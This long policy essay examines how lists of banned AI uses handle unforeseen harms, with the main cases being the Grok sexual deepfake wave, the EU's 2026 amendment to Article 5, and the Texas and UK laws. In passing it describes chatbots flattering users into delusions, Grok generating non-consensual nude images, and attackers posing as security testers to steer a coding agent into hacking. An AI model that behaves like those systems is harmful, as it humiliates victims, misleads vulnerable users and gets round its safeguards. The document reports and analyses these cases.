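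Researchers at MIT have since used a language model to help sort the database's incidents into the repository's categories. This is useful for following trends but is a weak test of foresight, because the categories date from 2024 and many of the incidents are older. A fair test would take a catalogue as it stood in, say, 2021 and have people who did not write it compare it with later incidents, using strict criteria for a match. With 777 risks to choose from, a lenient reader could match almost any incident to one of them, and such loose matches would be little evidence of foresight.

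### Listed, left off and hardly foreseen

Legislators did list some harms that were known in advance. In January 2020 the New York Times revealed that Clearview AI had copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet to build a search engine for the police. The AI Act of 2024 bans the untargeted collection of facial images for facial recognition databases. Listing worked in this case largely because legislators could see what Clearview had already done. The ban also concerns a specialised product with one purpose, so a legislator could describe it accurately without imagining what else the same software might do.

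Researchers had thoroughly documented other harms before EU lawmakers left them off the AI Act's list. Sexual deepfakes, which put a real person's likeness into sexual images, are the clearest example. In 2019 Deeptrace, a Dutch company that built tools to detect faked video, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography made without the subject's consent. Lawmakers knew about the technology, because the Act defines deepfakes and requires people who publish them to disclose that they are artificial. That requirement helps voters who might otherwise believe a forged speech, but it does little for a woman whose classmates are sharing a faked nude of her and already know it is fake.

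A smaller group of harms surprised almost everybody. From 2025 onwards, doctors and journalists described people who had developed delusions during long conversations with a chatbot that kept agreeing with them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, had asked in a 2023 editorial whether chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, but almost nobody else had raised the possibility, and hundreds of millions of people could already use the technology when he wrote. By the middle of 2025 Anthropic was listing "enabling delusional thinking" among the troubling behaviours that AI systems had shown.

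Part of the mechanism is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. People ask these models for advice on matters where this could do damage. CalcSnippets' *Six Percent of Claude Conversations Seeking Life Advice* reports that Anthropic studied 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that about 6% sought personal guidance. Three-quarters of those concerned health, careers, relationships or money. Hardly anybody had predicted the harm from sycophancy, but Anthropic could reduce it after observing it. The company identified the situations in which Claude was most likely to flatter people about their relationships and wrote artificial training examples based on them. The next version of the model was sycophantic half as often in conversations about relationships, and it improved in other areas as well.

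The harm from AI companions would have been difficult to put on a prohibited-use list in any case. Children of the Digital Age draws from Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) the point that the danger may lie in how a conversation develops over weeks, with no single reply that anyone would call harmful. A ban has to specify what it prohibits, and here each message might be kind on its own.

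### A kind of harm and a particular use

Whether delusions count as foreseen depends on how precisely one describes them. People have long worried about emotional dependence on conversational programs. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Weidinger and colleagues included excessive trust in humanlike systems on their 2021 list. The general harm of people trusting a talking machine too much was therefore foreseen decades ago, but the specific harm of a general-purpose assistant agreeing with a lonely man for three weeks until he believes he has discovered a new physics was not.

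The same is true of other harms. Fraud, humiliation, discrimination and dependence are much older than computers, and there are fairly few such kinds of harm. The MIT researchers sorted 777 risks into only 23 subdomains. Particular uses are far more numerous and change every few months, as the Economic Index shows. Experts as a group have named the kinds of harm fairly reliably, though individual experts have left large gaps, but nobody has named the uses well.

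A list of prohibited uses has to name specific uses. The forecast of "various mental health concerns" was correct, but no company could have obeyed a ban on them. It would not have known whether to change its training, its age checks or the length of its conversations, and a court would have had nothing definite to enforce. A more precise prediction is more useful to a legislator but also more likely to be wrong. A law can be less precise if it names a kind of harm and requires companies to look for the particular uses themselves. For example, it could name self-harm, over which families have sued chatbot companies.

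Even when a kind of harm is well known, people can fail to foresee how a model will be used to cause it. Deeptrace mostly described videos on specialised pornography sites, which took some skill to make and then had to be uploaded. The later scandal over Grok, a general-purpose chatbot built into the social network X, involved the same kind of harm, but users could now produce the images by typing a request under a woman's photograph. Someone who had read everything about sexual deepfakes in 2019 would have correctly predicted who the victims would be and that they would be humiliated, but might still have regulated the wrong companies.

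### Ignorance or choice

The delusions were probably left off the list because nobody thought of them. That doesn't explain the omission of sexual deepfakes, since evidence of them was public five years before the AI Act became law, and the Act regulates deepfakes in another way.

The EU did legislate against manipulated sexual images, but in a separate law. In May 2024, a month before it signed the AI Act, it adopted a directive on violence against women that requires member states to make it a crime to publish such images of a person without consent. Member states have until June 2027 to comply. This division of labour is defensible, because the person who publishes the image does the harm and criminal law has long dealt with such people. But leaving the maker of the tool out of both bans was a decision about whom to hold responsible, whether or not anyone debated it in those terms.

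The two explanations call for different remedies. Ignorance calls for better evidence, such as usage data opened to independent researchers and prompt reports of incidents, and for a way to amend the law quickly once the evidence arrives. Better evidence would have done little about sexual deepfakes, because the legislature already had it. Those who wanted to ban the tools needed more votes, or a scandal large enough to change legislators' votes, and a faster amending procedure would not have helped them until a majority wanted to use it.

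In practice, it is hard to tell whether legislators failed to foresee a harm or chose not to ban it, because their attention is limited and a harm can be well known to specialists without reaching the people who draft the text. A rough test is whether the evidence was public before the vote and whether anyone proposed a ban. If a legislature considered a ban and rejected it, its members made a choice. If the evidence was public and nobody proposed anything, legislators may not have been paying attention, which is somewhere between a failure of foresight and a choice. More research would not fix that, but it might be fixed by requiring officials to review the incident databases every year and explain publicly why they had left a recurring harm off the list.

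## What happened when the EU's list of banned practices missed a harmful use?

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the prohibited practices. When it began to apply on 2 February 2025, it had eight entries, and none covered sexual deepfakes. By the end of that year, people were using Grok to make them in very large numbers, and the EU spent much of 2026 adding them to the list.

### The eight original entries

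The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published a copy of the Act with the 2026 changes marked. Some of the eight original entries in the list of banned practices are defined by a technique or a purpose, and others by an effect or a setting.

| Practice banned from February 2025 | What the wording turns on | How a general-purpose model could be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation or deception | Technique, effect on behaviour and significant harm | A chatbot talks a user into a ruinous investment |
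| Exploiting age, disability or hardship | Victim's vulnerability, effect on behaviour and significant harm | A companion chatbot isolates a lonely teenager |
| Social scoring | Purpose, and unfair treatment that follows | An official has a chatbot rank benefit claimants by their social media posts |
| Predicting crime from profiling alone | Purpose and method | A police officer asks how likely someone is to offend, given their personality |
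| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | Technique | An AI agent writes and runs the scraping software |
| Emotion recognition at work or school | Setting | A manager uploads a video of a meeting and asks who looked angry |
| Sorting people by race, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Trait inferred | An employer uploads staff photographs and asks who is gay |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Setting, user and purpose | Hardly at all, since it needs cameras and a database of faces |

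All eight entries on the list forbid using the systems they describe, and all but the one on live facial recognition also forbid selling them. But the entries on crime prediction, face scraping, emotion recognition and biometric sorting contain the words "for this specific purpose". A developer whose chatbot can read faces, but who never offered it for judging employees' moods, can therefore argue that only the employer broke the law. The entries on manipulation and exploitation are wider. They cover a system that has the effect of distorting someone's behaviour, so a developer could breach them without intending to. They might even cover a companion chatbot that persuades a teenager to stop seeing friends, although the list doesn't name that use. An authority would have to prove that the chatbot caused significant harm.

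On 4 February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the eight bans. They are not binding (DLA Piper, 2025), but they guide the authorities that enforce the Act and the companies that have to comply with it. The Commission considers that the bans also apply to general-purpose systems, and that providers share responsibility with deployers for how people use them. It says a provider should not sell a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, or that customers are reasonably likely to use for a banned practice. It expects providers to build in effective and verifiable safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as these are feasible and proportionate, and to exclude the banned practices in their terms of use.

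Developers were therefore already supposed to take precautions under the guidelines, but only against the listed practices. For example, a developer was supposed to consider that a manager might ask a model which employee looked angry, but Article 5 gave it no reason to consider that the manager might upload a photograph of that employee and ask for an image of her undressed.

### Grok at the turn of the year

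Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had owned the social network X since March 2025. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) reports that Grok had been available on X since 2024 and that users could generate text and images with it there. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any photograph posted on the network. People began replying to women's pictures, asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly under the original. Children were also targeted, and Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) describes pictures in which users undressed them, put them in sexual positions or showed them suffering physical harm.

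The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in the eleven days from 29 December. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times reported at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

Neither figure is a count of victims. The campaign group counted images of people in swimwear or underwear and did not look at the requests, so its total includes invented people and perhaps adults who wanted a picture of themselves. Vergnolle treats the 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images, but it is an estimate from a sample, and some of the images may fall outside the legal definition. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million images showed a real person who had not consented, people were making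 more than 27,000 such images a day, which is more than all the deepfake videos Deeptrace had counted online in 2019.

On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in replies. About a week later it announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, though reporters could still get such pictures from the separate Grok app. Within three weeks, X had added at least a partial safeguard that it could have added before launch. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the product had tens of millions of monthly users.

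### Why none of the eight entries fitted

The ban on manipulation, probably the first a lawyer would have considered in January 2026, did not cover Grok's edits of people's photographs. It protects people whose decisions a system distorts, and a woman whose photograph a stranger edits makes no decision. The stranger was not manipulated either, since he got what he asked for, and most people who saw the picture knew it was fake. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities fails for the same reason, even when the photograph shows a child, because the child never used the system. The list also bans some uses of facial images, but Grok did not process faces to build a recognition database or infer anyone's religion.

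The ban on manipulation probably does not cover the effect of sexual deepfakes on women's behaviour. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, write that these deepfakes have a "silencing effect" on women and limit their part in democratic life. That could count as distorting their behaviour, but the ban also requires the system to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. A woman who leaves X to avoid abuse has probably made a well-informed decision.

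### The laws that did apply

X already had duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online platforms. The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. The legislature did not have to foresee a chatbot that edits photographs, because it had named a type of service and some broad kinds of harm, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children.

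On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The legal basis is Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which contain the duties to assess and mitigate risks (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised" (Law Society of Ireland, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, 2026).

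The evidence against X looks strong. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also considered whether X could leave Grok out of the reports by treating it as a separate service. She concluded that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

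When Vergnolle published her analysis on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the case began, the Commission had still not announced an outcome. That isn't unusually slow, since the Commission opened an earlier DSA case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million, over matters such as misleading blue ticks, in December 2025. But a duty that plainly covered Grok has so far had no legal consequence for X.

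Data protection law applied as well, since a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data. In February 2026, 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement reminding AI companies of their legal duties, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*. Ireland's regulator opened an inquiry into X the same month. Child sexual abuse material was already a crime throughout the EU. Protection for adults was patchier, because the deadline for implementing the directive on violence against women had not yet passed. In Germany, sexual deepfakes were not yet a separate criminal offence, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*.

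Vergnolle asks whether the EU should have enforced these laws vigorously instead of writing a new one. Her case is persuasive for Grok on X, because the company left Grok out of three risk reports and might well have ignored a ninth prohibition in Article 5 too. Her case is weaker for "nudification" apps and websites, whose only function is to undress people in photographs. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, point out that the DSA's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU.

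In their own audit, the researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 affected, 46 of them women. That is about one in six of the women, though the count includes traces in search results of content that may have disappeared or never existed. Sexual fakes of eight women were still online. Another measure counted 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool next to a politician's portrait or biography.

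### Adding two entries

The Commission had already proposed a bill to amend the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, mainly to simplify the Act and postpone its high-risk duties. The bill contained no ban on sexual deepfakes, but Parliament and the national governments took up the idea after the scandal. Their negotiators reached a compromise on 6 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The European Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. These numbers are a weak measure of support for the ban, because members were voting on the postponements and simplifications at the same time. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and providers had until 2 December to comply with the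 ban.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to the list of banned practices in Article 5(1). Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without their explicit consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material. It does not require an identifiable child, and the preamble expressly includes wholly synthetic material. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explanation by a network of reporting hotlines, notes that such material need not originate from a photograph of any child. Police and safety testers may still produce it where national law gives them a defence. Counted as a single practice, the two points bring the list to nine.

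Point (ba) does not cover many of the pictures that caused the scandal. The preamble defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and it excludes partly nude pictures that show none of these. Putting a stranger in an ordinary bikini is therefore not covered, although a transparent or very small one might be. The legislature may have drawn the line here to allow "try-on applications", which the preamble mentions and which let customers see themselves in clothes before buying them. A ban on "sexualised" pictures would have covered more of the abuse, but swimwear shops and courts would have had to work out what the word meant. The wording was difficult even though legislators had millions of examples to look at by then.

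The new points in Article 5 ban use only when a deployer sets out to make the forbidden material, and people acting privately don't count as deployers. A schoolboy who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate does not breach Article 5, though he may commit a crime under national law. The ban therefore depends almost entirely on what providers do.

### A duty of care inside a ban

One of the two ways a provider can breach the new points is by selling a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. This ordinary prohibition works well against nudification apps, because the advertisement is usually enough to prove the intended purpose.

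A provider that never intended such material can also be in breach if two conditions hold. First, the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system that people can obtain without significant technical modification. Second, the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent such material and to correct misuse that the provider observes or learns of from reports. A general-purpose image editor nearly always meets the first condition, because requests for such material are foreseeable to anyone who has heard of Grok, so whether the editor is legal to sell depends on its safeguards.

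Two companies might build photo editors on the same model. One trains its editor to refuse sexual requests about real people, scans the pictures before showing them and closes the accounts of people who keep trying. The other does nothing. Only the second company is in breach, although the model in both editors can produce the forbidden pictures. If somebody uses a new trick to get a nude image out of the first editor, that alone does not put the company in breach, but it has to respond once it knows. By contrast, no safeguard makes it legal to sell a system for social scoring.

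For general-purpose systems, the new entry is a duty of care on a very narrow subject. In Kaplow's terms, it is partly a rule and partly a standard. The legislature specified the harm in advance, down to the parts of the body, but left the provider to choose the precautions and an authority or court to judge them afterwards. The preamble's examples of precautions include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, usage restrictions and detection of abuse. The preamble also sets higher expectations for a provider that keeps control of its system through a website or platform, which may have to follow up and report misuse. If someone circumvents the precautions, the corrective measures need only be reasonable for the particular system, given how the provider released it, for instance as open source.

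Unlike a ban on fraud, this duty does not depend on knowing what the user intends, because the forbidden content is in the picture itself. The provider has to recognise a request for a nude picture of a real person. Consent is harder to establish, since a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. The preamble therefore requires systems intended to make nude images of real people to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Most general-purpose services will presumably find it cheaper to refuse such requests.

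The wording on safeguards in the two new bans also makes it less clear how to read the eight older ones, which contain no test of reasonable safeguards. A provider accused of selling a manipulative chatbot could argue that the Commission's 2025 guidelines offered every provider much the same test. Its opponent could reply that legislators wrote the test only into the new bans, and would have added it to the older ones if they had wanted it there. A court may eventually have to decide. If it accepted the opponent's argument, the older bans would be stricter for developers of general-purpose systems than the Commission seems to have intended.

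### How vague is "reasonable and adequate"?

A provider could object that it cannot tell in advance whether its safeguards are good enough. The possible fine makes this more serious, since it can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay €700 million for misjudging its safeguards. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is whichever figure is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification app with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000, even though its operator can have no doubt about what the law forbids.

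The text does not fully specify how good the safeguards must be. Article 5 requires them to "reliably prevent" the outcome. Under the preamble, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If users of an image service make 100,000 abusive requests a day and its filters stop 99.9% of them, the service still produces 100 forbidden pictures a day. A court could reasonably find that this is a sufficient reduction, or that it is not reliable prevention. The preamble can guide how the court interprets Article 5 but cannot override it.

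Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, what a provider must do generally depends on the misuse it can foresee and on what is feasible and proportionate for its system. This makes sense because a fixed set of filters would soon be out of date and people would learn to get round it. The Commission has also drafted guidelines specifically on the new bans. It published the draft on 2 December 2026, the day the bans took effect, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore have to comply for more than five weeks before they can read a final version.

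The vagueness often matters less than the objection suggests. Selling an image editor with no safeguard against undressing children in photos would fail any version of the test. Courts can also compare a product's safeguards with the state of the art. Vergnolle reports that people suing over Grok already claim it lacked "industry-standard guardrails". But if every company neglects the same safeguard, the state of the art will not include it. In December 2025, Wired reported that users were getting bikini deepfakes out of Google's and OpenAI's chatbots too.

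### Eleven months or seven years

The first wave of Grok images appeared at the end of December 2025, and a rule against them became binding just over eleven months later, on 2 December 2026. That is fast for the EU, which took 39 months to get the AI Act from proposal to entry into force. The speed was partly luck, because the Omnibus was already before Parliament and the national governments when the scandal broke. The worst of the wave lasted less than three weeks, so the rule came too late to help the people in those pictures.

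DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photographs, preceded Grok. It appeared in June 2019 and drew so much criticism that its maker withdrew it within days. Counted from then, the EU took 89 months, or almost seven and a half years. Most of that time passed before anyone drafted a ban, and negotiating it took only a few months. The delay is therefore good evidence that a well-documented harm can stay off a list until a scandal makes it politically urgent, but it does little to show that the EU cannot amend a list quickly.

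Adding the use to the list soon brought advantages. An authority that finds an app advertised for undressing women does not have to argue about systemic risks or wait for an annual report. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used the DSA to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading through their services. Such requests are easier to make, and harder to evade, when the product itself is illegal. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, quotes Michael McNamara, who helped lead Parliament's work on the law, promising to stop the harm "at source".

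The ban may be hard to enforce at the source. On 3 December, one day into the ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the ban, but operators outside the EU have little reason to answer letters from a national authority. Shultz and colleagues want the law to cover the gateway pages they found, which may fall outside the ban because a page of links and portraits is not an AI system. They also want it to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

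National authorities are the main enforcers of Article 5, but the Omnibus makes the Commission responsible for AI systems embedded in very large platforms, such as Grok on X. It also makes the platform's own risk assessment under the DSA the "first point of entry" for examining those systems. The Commission can still investigate a breach of Article 5 directly, and it will probably need to because X's assessments left Grok out.

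The two new entries, like the old ones, cover only what legislators named. Vergnolle describes Grok pictures that showed physical harm as well as nudity. A realistic picture of a real schoolgirl, fully clothed but badly beaten, can also humiliate and frighten her, and neither new entry forbids selling a system that makes such pictures on request.

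## Can a ban reach a tool that was not made for the banned purpose?

Two products can each turn a photograph of a clothed stranger into a realistic nude. One is an app sold for that purpose. The other is a general image model whose customers mostly design posters and restore old family pictures. A ban could be based on what the seller intended, what a reasonable observer would think the product is for, or what the product can do. Any of these tests can cover the app, but whether the ban also covers the general model depends on which test is used.

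Sellers rarely write down a bad intention, so courts have to infer it. In a 1984 copyright case, the US Supreme Court allowed Sony to sell video recorders, although people used them to copy television programmes, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it ruled that Grokster, a file-sharing company, could be liable for its users' copying even though its software also had lawful uses. The Court inferred Grokster's intent from its efforts to attract former users of Napster, a service that had lost in court over the same kind of copying, from its lack of filters, and from advertising income that rose with use of the software. The Court added that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself to show intent. On this reasoning, a general image model would be treated like the video recorder unless its developer promoted the abuse.

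### Texas and the word "sole"

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also known as HB 149, took effect on 1 January 2026. Baker Botts' *Texas Enacts Responsible AI Governance Act* explains that the original proposal resembled the EU AI Act, while the final law prohibits specific practices and makes liability depend on intent. The text in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) contains these prohibitions:

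| Practice | Who must obey | Intent or purpose required |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | Developers and deployers | The system is built or used in a way that "intentionally aims" at this |
| Social scoring | Government bodies | Intent to assign a score |
| Identifying people from biometric data or images gathered without consent | Government bodies | Identification as the purpose |
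| Restricting constitutional rights | Developers and deployers | "Sole intent" |
| Unlawful discrimination | Developers and deployers, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Intent to discriminate |
| Child sexual abuse images and illegal sexual deepfakes | Developers and distributors | "Sole intent" |
| Sexual text chats in which the system imitates a child | Developers and distributors | Intentional development or distribution |

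The undressing app is the easiest case for this law, but because the law requires "sole" intent, even its seller could add a button that removes lamp posts from holiday pictures and argue that the app has two purposes. A court could reject that argument, but the attorney general would have to show that the second purpose was a sham. The prohibition does not reach the developer of the general model. Even if the developer had no safeguards and knew that thousands of customers used the model to make fake nudes, producing those images would not be its sole intent.

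The intent test also misses harms that nobody intended, which are much of what goes wrong with general-purpose models. A CV screener may mark women down because of patterns in old hiring decisions, but under the Texas law a discriminatory effect is not enough on its own to prove intent. A companion chatbot may agree with a teenager's plan to hurt himself because its training rewarded agreement, but the ban on encouraging self-harm does not apply unless someone intended that result.

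The prohibition on sexual chats may reach further because it lacks the word "sole". It could be read to require that the developer meant the system to imitate a child, or only that the developer intentionally released a chatbot that users can prompt to imitate one. The second reading could include a general-purpose chatbot.

The law's defences protect developers further. A defendant is not liable if "another person" used its system in a prohibited way, or if it discovered the violation through its own testing or feedback from others. The second defence is sensible, because without it a company that looked for problems would be collecting evidence against itself. The law also presumes that defendants used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", although none of the prohibitions mentions reasonable care.

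Only the attorney general can sue, though licensing agencies can impose some follow-up sanctions. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to correct the violation. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. A company that corrects the problem within the 60 days and documents how faces no lawsuit. Much of the enforcement may therefore consist of letters that outsiders never see, so the number of court cases will be a poor measure of whether the law works.

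### What a reasonable person would think the tool is for

The UK made supplying nudification tools a crime under a section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that came into force on 29 June 2026. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a tool "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", which roughly means fake nude or sexual pictures of a person. The tool can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and a director who consents to the company's offence is also guilty.

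According to the Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on human rights, this is a strict liability offence, so the prosecution does not have to prove what the developer intended. It must show that the defendant made or supplied the tool, and that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was made or supplied for this use. The defendant then has a defence if they can prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool from making such images without consent. The memorandum argues that this burden is fair because defendants know what precautions they took.

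The app's advertisement settles what a reasonable person would think. Its seller could not escape liability just by saying that the people in the pictures might have consented, because the offence also covers tools for making consensual images (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). He would have to rely on the defence and show that he had done everything reasonable to keep out pictures of people who had not consented.

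The general model is a harder case. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told the House of Lords that the offence applies "irrespective of whether that is a primary purpose", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). An editor with a button for removing clothes would therefore be covered even if 99% of its customers only retouched landscapes. Without the button, the outcome would depend on the words "for use as" in the statute. A department store sells kitchen knives that can kill, but it does not supply them for use as weapons. Courts will apply the statute rather than the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, which refers more loosely to a tool that "can generate" such images, a description that on its face would include many general image models.

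A reasonable person's view of what a model is for may also change after its release. Suppose a developer learns in March that its users are making 10,000 fake nudes a day. In April it promotes the image editor to those users, and by May it still hasn't added a filter. A jury might decide that the developer was by then supplying the model for this use among others. The same facts would not prove "sole intent" under Texas law.

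Ministers seem to have intended online safety duties, rather than the criminal offence, to cover general-purpose products. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told the House of Commons that chatbots such as Grok would have to remove illegal images under these duties, which the Act allows ministers to extend (Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026)). How far the offence reaches will depend partly on the police. The Home Office published guidance for them on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence came into force (Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026)).

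The Act has a parallel offence for tools that make child sexual abuse images. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence targets AI models "optimised" to create such material. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, objected that the bill did not address general-purpose models that users can "jailbreak", meaning trick into ignoring their safeguards (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). He supported an amendment by Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, that would have required providers to assess and address the risk of people using their services to make these images. The amendment's explanatory statement, in the amendment papers for the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, noted that the government had committed only to allowing such assessments.

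The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121. The government argued that it would duplicate the online safety rules and create legal uncertainty, while the Conservative spokesman asked what standard anyone would use to judge the assessments. Kidron replied that Parliament usually passes a duty first and leaves the regulator to write the guidance. She also said the government had narrowed her original proposal to cover only files made "deliberately and exclusively" for child sexual abuse.

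### Sparing the general tool or banning it

A legislature that wants to avoid intent tests could ban any tool capable of producing the forbidden pictures. Peers voted for something like this, which Solicitor News describes as an offence of possessing software "capable of producing nude images of another person". Read literally, those words would criminalise a designer for having a general image model on her laptop. The government opposed the offence, mainly because people tend to use nudification tools online without possessing them. Levitt had earlier warned that a similar proposal might cover a tool downloaded as code but not the same tool on a website.

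| Test | App sold to undress people | General image model that can do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sole intent, as in Texas | Banned, unless the seller has a genuine second purpose | Allowed, even without safeguards |
| Apparent purpose, as in the UK | Banned, unless the seller took all reasonable steps | Depends on how the developer supplies it and what steps it took |
| Capability alone | Banned | Banned, even with good safeguards |

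One argument for judging tools by what they can do is that a schoolgirl whose classmates share a fake nude of her is no better off if it came from a tool made for other purposes. General tools also have far more users than specialist apps, and their developers can install a filter before anyone is hurt. A test based on intent gives developers little reason to do so, and may even reward them for not finding out what their customers are doing. Levitt told the Lords that criminal law rarely punishes accidents, and Kidron answered that someone who accidentally poisons children's food does not get "a free pass".

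The case for looking at intent is that nearly every useful tool can also do harm. People have made fake nudes with Photoshop for decades, but few would have wanted to ban it. An image model generates nudes using what it has learned about skin, light and anatomy, which it also needs for swimwear catalogues and medical illustrations. Removing nude pictures from the training data helps, but someone with a copy of the model can restore the ability with further training. A developer also cannot prove that no request will ever get past its safeguards, so a strict capability ban would force it to withdraw the product or risk prison for what a user types.

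The argument from intent is convincing against a flat ban on capable tools but much weaker against a requirement to take precautions. Kidron's comparison also supports the weaker requirement, since a food company must by law keep poison out of its products but may still own a kitchen. The UK defence of "all reasonable steps" and the EU's 2026 ban both move towards requiring precautions. But a developer then has to know which steps are reasonable, and it cannot learn that from the name of the banned use.

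### The developers' own lists

Developers had their own lists of prohibited uses before either law existed. A usage policy is part of a company's contract with its customers. Breaking it is not a crime, but the company can close the customer's account. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids weapons development, malicious hacking, sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content. It also forbids social scoring and inferring people's emotions at work or school, much as the EU's list does, and it applies to customers outside Europe. It prohibits academic dishonesty too, which few legislatures would make an offence.

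A company can add or remove bans on its list much faster than a parliament can. In August 2025 Anthropic announced new rules against using AI agents for hacking, which took effect a month later. The same announcement relaxed its restrictions on political content. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses without any public debate.

Enforcement usually begins with automated classifiers, smaller programs that flag suspicious requests or answers. The company may then block the answer, have an employee look at the account, warn the customer or close the account. It can also see patterns that a single request would not reveal. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that they were testing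 a client's defences. Anthropic noticed the activity through monitoring in September and banned the accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation, but by then the attackers had broken into a few of their targets.

Transparency reports show that companies enforce these policies, but not how well. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. The increase might reflect more abuse, more users, new ways to upload images or better detection. By October 2025, OpenAI had also reported disrupting more than 40 networks that broke its rules, but it chose which cases to describe publicly. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. None of these figures includes the violations that the companies missed, and banned customers can often open new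 accounts. To measure the missed cases, outside researchers would need a random sample of conversations that the classifiers had not flagged.

### After the download

None of this enforcement works on an open-weight model, which runs on the user's own computer, where its developer can't monitor it. Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022 under a licence that forbade harassment and the exploitation of children. The standard software included a filter for nude images, which users could switch off by changing a few lines of code. The licence still applied to them, but Stability AI had no practical way to find out who broke it.

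People can also train a downloaded model to do what its developer left out. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to reproduce identifiable people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Making one took as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a consumer computer. Not every variant was meant for sexual images, though the descriptions often made that purpose clear. Download counts do not show how many pictures anyone made. In May 2025 Civitai, the main site in the study, banned models of real people. The ban stopped new downloads from the site but did not remove copies already on users' computers.

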